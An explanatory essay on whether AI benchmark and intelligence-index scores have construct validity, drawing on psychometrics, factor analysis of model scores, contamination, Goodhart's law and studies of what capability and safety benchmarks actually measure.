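# Do AI capability and intelligence scores measure what they claim, and what happens when people and systems optimise for them?

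## How a measure of something unobservable is judged

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers give the tasks to several AI models and compare their scores. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, others of software bugs to repair or visual puzzles. Their developers usually name an ability they want the score to measure, such as reasoning, coding skill or general intelligence. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and regulators rely on them to judge what the model can do.

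Nobody can observe reasoning or intelligence directly, so a tester has to infer them from right and wrong answers. Psychologists have had this problem with people for more than a century, and they call such an attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and mathematical ability are both constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct the tester names. For any AI score, one can ask how much of that support exists, and how much remains once developers start working to raise the score.

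### From word problems to "reasoning"

GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2021, is a convenient example because it is simple. It contains about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. Each problem is an item, meaning a single question in a test. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at £3 each. How much money does the baker take? A model has to find the 6 afternoon loaves, add them to the 12, multiply by 3 and answer 54.

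*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain with four links. For GSM8K, the phenomenon, or construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to write short answers to its word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives a point only when the answer is the same as the stored one. The claim is whatever people conclude from the total score, for instance that one model reasons better than another.

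Each link can fail separately. Under exact match, a model that sets up the baker's problem correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong scores zero, just like a model that guesses wrongly. A model that has memorised the answer gets full marks. Besides reasoning, the task requires understanding English and doing arithmetic. GSM8K's makers knew this and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather have the model write a formula for the scoring program to evaluate, so that scores don't depend on whether a model has a calculator. They also point to tests on newly written problems of the same kind, where models did markedly worse. The likely cause is contamination, meaning the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that problems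 arise when readers treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

People understandably read a benchmark score as a measure of a broader ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care little about any particular maths benchmark. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Kearns suggests combining many maths benchmarks so that, by the law of large numbers, the faults of each matter less. This works for faults that differ from one benchmark to the next. If a model was trained on web text containing the answers to five benchmarks, averaging the five scores will not remove the resulting inflation.

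### What counts as evidence

Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what a publisher should investigate before selling a psychological test. The committee settled on four kinds of validity.

Predictive validity is evidence that a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. An employer, for example, may care about applicants' scores on a block manipulation test only if they forecast how well the applicants later do the job. Concurrent validity is evidence that a score correlates with something else measured at about the same time. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can check whether the same pupils do well on both. Content validity comes from defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. A multiplication test that draws at random from all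 pairs of two-digit numbers has content validity almost by construction. Construct validity is needed when no outcome or universe of items fully defines what the tester wants to measure, as is the case for most AI benchmarks with ambitious names.

Cronbach and Meehl use an invented test, X, to illustrate the work involved. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) That is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, and 0.68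 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. No single correlation settles the question, but together they fit anxiety much better than ambition.

They called the web of expected relationships a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and with observable things. Temperature shows how such a network grows. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold, then noticed that mercury expands when things feel hotter and that it gave more regular results than touch did. Physicists later explained why with a theory of moving molecules. By then, people relied on the thermometer instead of the sense of touch they had first used to check it.

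Validity on this view comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a "creativity test" correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with people's success at an inventive laboratory puzzle, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the share that does reflect creativity. That share would therefore lie between 36% and 84%. Most tests lack even bounds this wide. Psychologists often fail to meet the standard that AI researchers borrow from them. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed the advice to quantify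 validity, so the construct validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

A test can fail to measure its construct in two main ways. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score on these benchmarks therefore does not predict how well a model handles large, awkward numbers. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Cronbach and Meehl mention a maths test on which many students go wrong by misreading the question, so a low score may reflect poor reading rather than weak maths. Similarly, a model can solve a problem and still lose the mark for a misplaced bracket in its output.

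### Separating the trait from the method

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to catch irrelevant variance that comes from the form of a test. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates everything with everything. The result is a multitrait-multimethod matrix. This one has invented numbers:

| | Maths, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Maths, written answer | Reading, written answer |
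|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | – | | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.40 | – | | |
| Maths, written answer | 0.75 | 0.30 | – | |
| Reading, written answer | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.42 | – |

The two maths tests correlate at 0.75 and the two reading tests at 0.72, despite their different formats. This is convergent validity, evidence that tests of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different constructs agree less. Here, the correlations between maths and reading tests are well below 0.72, even for pairs that share a format (0.40 and 0.42). If the two multiple-choice tests had correlated at 0.85, skill at multiple choice would have explained the scores better than skill at either subject.

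High agreement alone is therefore weak evidence, and for AI it is weaker still. Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks can agree closely even if they have little else in common. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, a method of finding a few dimensions behind many correlated scores. A maths benchmark that agrees with other maths benchmarks, but agrees just as well with a French history test, has passed only half of Campbell and Fiske's check.

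### Consequences or causes

Psychologists have never agreed on what all this evidence is meant to establish. Samuel Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, the American test publisher, argued for a broader notion of validity. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1994) calls the usual division into content, criterion and construct validity "fragmented and incomplete", above all because it leaves out the social consequences of using scores. For Messick (1995), an inquiry into validity has to cover the actual and potential consequences of a test, especially where they bear on bias and fairness. Suppose a school entrance exam in maths has instructions in difficult English, and immigrant children who are good at maths fail it and lose their places. On Messick's view, the lost places belong in the validity inquiry because they help to reveal that the exam was partly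 testing English.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replied with a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, the consequences of using a test have no bearing on its validity, and correlations are only clues to it. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age, but a tape measure does not test vocabulary. A test could also show all the expected correlations and still measure nothing, if the attribute did not exist. On this account, Messick mistook validation, the work of finding things out about a test, for validity, which is a fact about the test whether or not anyone has found it out.

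The dispute affects which questions to ask about GSM8K. Someone who follows Messick would ask whether the evidence supports the decisions people make using the scores. For a follower of Borsboom, the question is whether language models have an attribute of multi-step reasoning, and whether differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is hard to establish because no accepted theory explains what such reasoning in a model consists of. But Borsboom's account makes clear why contamination is a problem. If memorised answers produce the high score, reasoning does not, however well the score correlates with other scores. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, compared the two concepts of validity and related them to scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe things that really exist. Some philosophers have since treated the two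 concepts as compatible, with Borsboom's account describing what must be true of a valid test and an account like Messick's describing how someone could become justified in trusting one.

### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

Some AI researchers think that no amount of evidence could validate the most ambitious scores. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare a benchmark for general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms follow no scheme, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that any dataset is a finite collection of what particular people could get at a particular time, while "language understanding" and "visual understanding" have no such limits. Success on the dataset is evidence about tasks like those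 in it, and adding more tasks does not solve the problem.

Raji and colleagues support this with the histories of two famous benchmarks. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) began with about 30 suggested tasks from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers discarded many for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward file formats, and ended with eight or nine. No theory of language guided the choice, and the final set barely tests negation or the way context changes meaning. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was supposed to map the whole world of objects, but in the 2011 version 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Even so, Microsoft announced in 2021 that a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, was an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks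 for narrow, concrete tasks. For broader questions they prefer other methods, such as auditing a system for harms, analysing its errors, or removing components one at a time to see what each contributes.

A finite test can still represent something much larger. A poll of a thousand people can describe a country well because the pollster knows who the voters are and can sample them. Nobody has made a comparable list of what language understanding includes, so nobody can tell whether GLUE's nine tasks are a fair sample of it.

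Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a theory could fill that gap. They write the logic of a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M(F) of a set of models F, together with additional assumptions A, imply a conclusion I. Bolder conclusions require more assumptions. If the conclusion is only that a model will do equally well on new items of the same kind, it is enough that the model has not already seen the test items, that the items are independent random draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. A conclusion about other benchmarks requires evidence that performance carries over to them. A conclusion about the underlying task requires an argument that the items, the data and the metric capture that task properly.

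Measuring an abstract capability such as legal reasoning also requires a theory that explains what the capability is and how it relates to others, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory ties to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the effort is worthwhile because people use language models for thousands of different jobs, and nobody can build a benchmark for each. A sound score for a more abstract capability would be informative about many of these jobs at once.

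Their analysis of ImageNet shows what this approach can establish. The best error rate on the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, which people took as progress in image classification generally. Other researchers later built a new test set by the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same, and rankings also held up well on quite different image collections. So ImageNet results support the conclusion that one model classifies images better than another, but not that a model will have the same error rate on other images.

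This is a substantive reply to Raji and colleagues, but it holds only if certain conditions are met. Image classification is far narrower than general ability, and Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that their conditions for capability scores are easier to state than to meet, because it is unclear how "cognition" in a language model works or whether it resembles ours. Both sides would reject a GLUE score as a measure of general language understanding. They disagree about whether a better theory, which nobody has yet produced, could justify such a score.

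### What 445 benchmarks report

To find out how often benchmark makers attempt any of this, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

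Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% define the phenomenon they are meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks offer a widely agreed definition. Cronbach and Meehl explain why this matters. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Two laboratories that mean different things by "reasoning" or "harmlessness" have the same problem, and more data will not resolve their disagreement.

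Only 53.4% of the papers present any evidence that their benchmark is valid, and 35.2% compare it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, a necessary first step in testing convergent validity. Fewer than one in ten use complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the papers, all the benchmark's items came from readily available data, and in another 27.0%, some did.

Just 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is probably the least excusable gap, because it is so easy to fix. On a test of 200 independent items, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 5.5 points either way. A three-point lead on such a test may be due to chance.

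These percentages are not very precise. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their mean kappa was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random answering. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The 47.8% figure for "contested" definitions deserves less trust than the 16.0% figure for statistical tests, because whether a definition is contested is a matter of judgement, while the presence of a test is easy to check. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which produce some of the most widely quoted scores. It is hard to say whether including them would raise or lower the percentages.

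### When the score becomes the goal

The evidence so far concerns a score at one moment, when people use it to learn something. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described what happens when people use a measure for control. Central bankers had found what looked like stable relationships between the money supply, interest rates and incomes, but these broke down when the bankers tried to manage the economy through them. Any observed statistical regularity, Goodhart wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Donald Campbell, known for the multitrait-multimethod matrix, reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in the 1970s. The more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, Campbell held, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed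 to monitor. In schools, for example, achievement tests may be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but once the scores become the aim, they lose their value as indicators and the teaching suffers too. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the process being measured as well as the loss of information that Goodhart described. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. More recent writers have divided the law into four kinds of failure.

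Benchmarks come under this pressure as soon as they matter. Raji and colleagues recall that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to inflate claims about its products. Even when every developer acts in good faith, Bean and colleagues note, if a whole field works to improve on one popular benchmark, the methods that suit that benchmark survive, and over the years the effect resembles contamination.

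Scores may also rise because the models have got better, so a rise alone does not prove that the measure has been corrupted. Cronbach and Meehl, drawing on the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, distinguished the two cases using the example of pupils whose intelligence test scores go up after coaching. If their schoolwork improves too, the test has responded to a real change and remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, it was a poor measure. For a model trained with a benchmark in mind, the equivalent of schoolwork is performance on tasks that nobody was optimising for.

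## One intelligence score for a language model

The two best-known single-number rankings of language models are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Each combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one figure. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 56, GPT-5.5 at 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of the two best models with downloadable weights, at 44. Such figures are easy to compare, but they can measure a general ability only if the benchmarks all test a common ability. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether human tests do, and AI researchers now use their methods.

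### Two ways to get one number

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks for version 5.0.1, in four categories that each make up a quarter of the total:

| Category | Benchmarks and their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
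| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks, and CritPt consists of physics problems. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, and a third of its weight is for not making answers up.

Most of the scores are already percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons of models' work. The company converts this rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, which becomes 0.25, while a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.50. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same lead between two models would have counted twice as much in the total. A benchmark's influence therefore depends on how widely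 its scores are spread as well as on its published weight.

The last step is to average the four category scores. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category, for an index score of 26.0.

The benchmarks in the index change often. Version 4.1.1, as Artificial Analysis listed it, also had nine. Version 5.0.1 dropped five of them, including the science quiz GPQA Diamond and a version of GDPval, which compares models' work on professional tasks, and replaced the other four with newer editions. So a 56 on version 4.1.1 and a 56 on version 5.0.1 are scores on different tests. Some benchmarks have to be replaced because the best models have nearly solved them, and they no longer separate those models, but choosing replacements is hard. Lambert (2026),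 in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks for frontier models.

Epoch AI cannot simply take an average. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its index draws on 41 benchmarks, and few models have taken them all. In a plain average, a model that had taken only easy tests could beat a better one that had taken hard tests. The group therefore uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by

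expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59%.

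Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best fit all the observed scores. Suppose model A gets 80% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, while model B is tested only on the new one and gets 60%. A's two results show that the new benchmark is harder, so B ends up with the higher capability, although A has the highest single score. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are conventions, like the average of 100 for IQ, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

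This scale is most useful over long periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method, used it to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress, neither of which is possible with a single benchmark that models solve within two years. But the formula allows each model only one capability. If a model is better at maths and worse at law than its C implies, the fitting procedure has to treat the difference as noise. (Epoch AI does publish separate indices for maths and for software engineering.)

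Epoch AI defends the single scale by pointing to correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension reproduces most of the group's data. The group nicknamed the largest remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

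### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same kind of agreement among people. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found that almost all correlations between mental tests are positive. Spearman explained the pattern with a single hidden variable, the general factor or g, and devised the first form of factor analysis to estimate it.

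The idea is easiest to see with three tests. Suppose maths and reading scores correlate at 0.72, maths and coding at 0.63, and reading and coding at 0.56. Spearman's model treats each score as a multiple of g plus a part that is specific to that test:

- maths = a × g + a specific part
- reading = b × g + a specific part
- coding = c × g + a specific part

The multipliers a, b and c are the loadings. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with g, and every variable has the same scale, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. So ab = 0.72, ac = 0.63 and bc = 0.56. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so a is 0.9, b is 0.8 and c is 0.7.

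Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that goes with the factor: 81% for maths, 64% for reading and 49% for coding. On average, g accounts for about 65% of the total variance here. It accounts for all of the common variance, the part that the tests share, because the model has only one factor. Researchers often report a factor's share of common variance, which readers can mistake for its share of total variance.

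Three tests are too few to show that Spearman was right, because with three correlations and three unknown loadings, a solution nearly always exists. With a fourth test, the model can fail. If a chess test has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54 with maths, 0.48 with reading and 0.42 with coding. If its correlation with coding is 0.70 instead, one factor is not enough, and the analyst needs another that chess and coding share. Psychologists usually find such narrower group factors alongside g, for instance for verbal or spatial ability.

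Real correlations never fit perfectly, so analysts also need a rule for when to stop adding factors. One common rule, parallel analysis, is to run the same procedure on random numbers and keep only the factors stronger than those that appear by chance. Other rules keep more factors. For language models, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight among 60. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates test questions by the abilities they require, treats such conflicts as a sign that the data do not meet the preconditions for factor analysis. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for humans, and the right set for AI may be different.

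### One factor, many possible causes

Even a factor that fits perfectly may not correspond to a single ability. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a large number of unrelated abilities can produce the same correlations. Imagine 1,000 small, independent capacities, of which maths uses a random 810, reading 640 and coding 490. Maths and reading would share about 518 of them (1,000 × 0.81 × 0.64). If every capacity counts equally, their expected correlation is 518 / √(810 × 640), or 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 for maths and coding and 0.56 for reading and coding. A factor analyst would find a single factor with loadings of 0.9 for maths, 0.8 for reading and 0.7 for coding, although the example includes no general ability.

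Thomson's account fits language models fairly well. Nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand English, follow instructions, keep track of a long prompt and format the answer correctly. A model with these skills therefore scores higher on nearly every benchmark.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2006) introduced the mutualism model, in which the correlations arise because abilities help each other grow. For example, children with a larger vocabulary understand more of what they read, and reading enlarges their vocabulary. Suppose two abilities would be uncorrelated and equally variable across people if they developed independently, but each ends up 0.3 points higher for every point of the other. Their final levels will correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. In this model, g results from development and has no causal role.

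A factor may even come from a habit rather than an ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyses a bAbI task that tests basic deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped questions by which models got them right, the groups closely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models apparently differed partly in which animals they tend to name.

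All these accounts can fit the same table of correlations. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict a model's score on a new test, but it should matter to a company that trains a model hard on coding. If one ability lies behind all the scores, an improvement in it will carry over to maths and law. If Thomson was right, the training will help only on tests that use the capacities it improved.

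### Model size

*Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) was one of the first large factor analyses of language models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. The mean correlation across twelve tests was 0.73. Kearns recounts that they had hoped to recover several abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get a factor model of that kind to fit. The model that did fit had a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability".

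By two estimates, model size explains less than half of the variation in the general factor. A sceptic could suspect that the factor just measures size, because models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, do better at almost everything. But Kearns reports that size explained 25% of the variation in their general factor, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) puts the correlation at about 0.6, which would imply 36%.

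Kearns tested the sceptic's idea more directly, with 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The mean correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the mean correlation fell to 0.48. Size explained part of the correlation, but models that did better than their size predicted on one set still tended to do so on the others.

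Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusory stand-in for scale. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's own model, which includes size as an influence on abilities, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model also stretches the scores, so that a gain near the top or bottom of the range counts for more than the same gain in the middle. Kearns ran a version with the stretching but no information about size, and got 41%, 37% and 14%. So the stretching broke up the large factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. Kearns's model also predicted left-out puzzle sets with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

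For recent models, size is a poor guide to scores. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. Many companies no longer publish parameter counts. If something other than ability is raising all the scores together, it is more likely to be time than size.

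### Release date

Newer models have better training data and methods, and usually more computing power, so they score higher on nearly every benchmark. This can create a correlation between benchmark scores even when there is none among models of the same age. Suppose four models from 2023 score 10, 30, 20 and 20 in maths, and 20, 20, 10 and 30 in law. Four models from 2026 have the same scores plus 60 points on each test. The correlation between maths and law scores is zero within each year, but 0.95 across all eight models. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem with its own correlations, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

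Zhu measured how much of the general factor is associated with release date, using a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Dropping models with too few scores left 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, higher than Ilić and Gignac found. Parallel analysis supported a single factor. The first dimension accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, while in random data it would rarely exceed 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 that chance could produce. A single extracted factor accounts for all the common variance by construction, so Zhu extracted three for comparison. The first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

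Release date explained about half of the variation in that first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the date trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points before the analysis, and so reported the hypothesis as failed.

The uncertainty around the drop matters more than the near miss. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with date having no effect on the share or a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu admits that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns, because the plan treated the change from 72% to 41% as the effect of correcting for scale. The shares also depend heavily on how an analyst treats the scores. Stretching them broke up the dominant factor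 in Kearns's data but raised its share to 91.8% in Zhu's, so the close match between Kearns's 72% and Zhu's 74.5% does not mean much.

Zhu stresses that later models really are better, so subtracting the release-date trend removes real progress along with everything else that changed over time. The subtraction can still show whether the benchmarks agree among equally new models, and they did, with one factor remaining dominant. Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same period, since a ranking of models released many months apart will largely follow their release dates.

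### Do tests of paid work measure something else?

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or the multi-step use of software tools. One was GDPval, and another gave models banking tasks. If these tests measure an ability that exam-style benchmarks miss, they should form a separate factor. Zhu predicted that they would, once the effect of date was removed. This prediction also failed, because parallel analysis again supported only one factor.

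When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic tests loaded on the same one. A hard coding test (0.82) and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test (0.69), also loaded on it, so "economic" is a doubtful name for the factor. No rule for choosing the number of factors supported including it.

Zhu also ran a prediction test that hid one economic benchmark, summarised the other eleven, and used the summary to predict the hidden scores of models not used in the fitting. Predictions from a single average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 80.8% for predictions from three factors. The improvement in squared error was 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is small but probably not a fluke. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks.

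The gain appeared with two linear prediction methods, which add up weighted inputs, but not with two methods built on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits. With the tree methods, the three-factor summary did worse than the single average on all four benchmarks, by much more than it had gained with the linear methods (0.23 and 0.18). Zhu gives more weight to the linear results because those methods fitted the economic scores better overall. Tree methods also need plenty of data, and 96 configurations is not much. That is a reasonable defence, but Zhu's plan had not fixed the method in advance.

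A rule like parallel analysis can find a single factor even when several factors predict better, because it keeps only dimensions that stand out clearly from noise. With so few models, the bar is high, and a weaker dimension can fall below it and still carry some information. Using several factors also improved the linear predictions for the eight other benchmarks, on average by slightly more than for the four economic ones, so the extra information was not specific to paid work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the eleven predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would have been a stricter test of whether they add something new.

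### Reasoning, knowledge and safety

A single index would be less worrying if its component scores measured what their names suggest. To test this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They analysed 48 of these, after dropping four that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting distorted the results. Each benchmark had a label for its concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They then applied Campbell and Fiske's two checks: benchmarks with the same label should rank models alike, and those with different labels should agree less.

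Capability benchmarks passed the first check and mostly failed the second. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests. Only summarisation looked like a separate ability. The researchers confirmed this with individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether a model would get a question right, once using a single ability for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The results therefore gave no reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as different abilities.

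The method can detect when benchmarks measure different abilities. Refusal benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise them for refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and modelling separate abilities instead of a single one improved accuracy by 0.062 for these pairs of benchmarks.

By contrast, many correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, were near zero or negative. A good score on one bias test is therefore little evidence of how a model would do on another. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability tests than with others of their own kind. Ren and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Safetywashing* that a model's rank on many safety benchmarks correlates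 strongly with its general capability. On such benchmarks, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from their format. Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks, using the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which come in several formats. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. The sharpest divide was between benchmarks that use another language model as a judge and all the rest. When the researchers coded format as only that distinction, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Bias tests showed the same pattern, since scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

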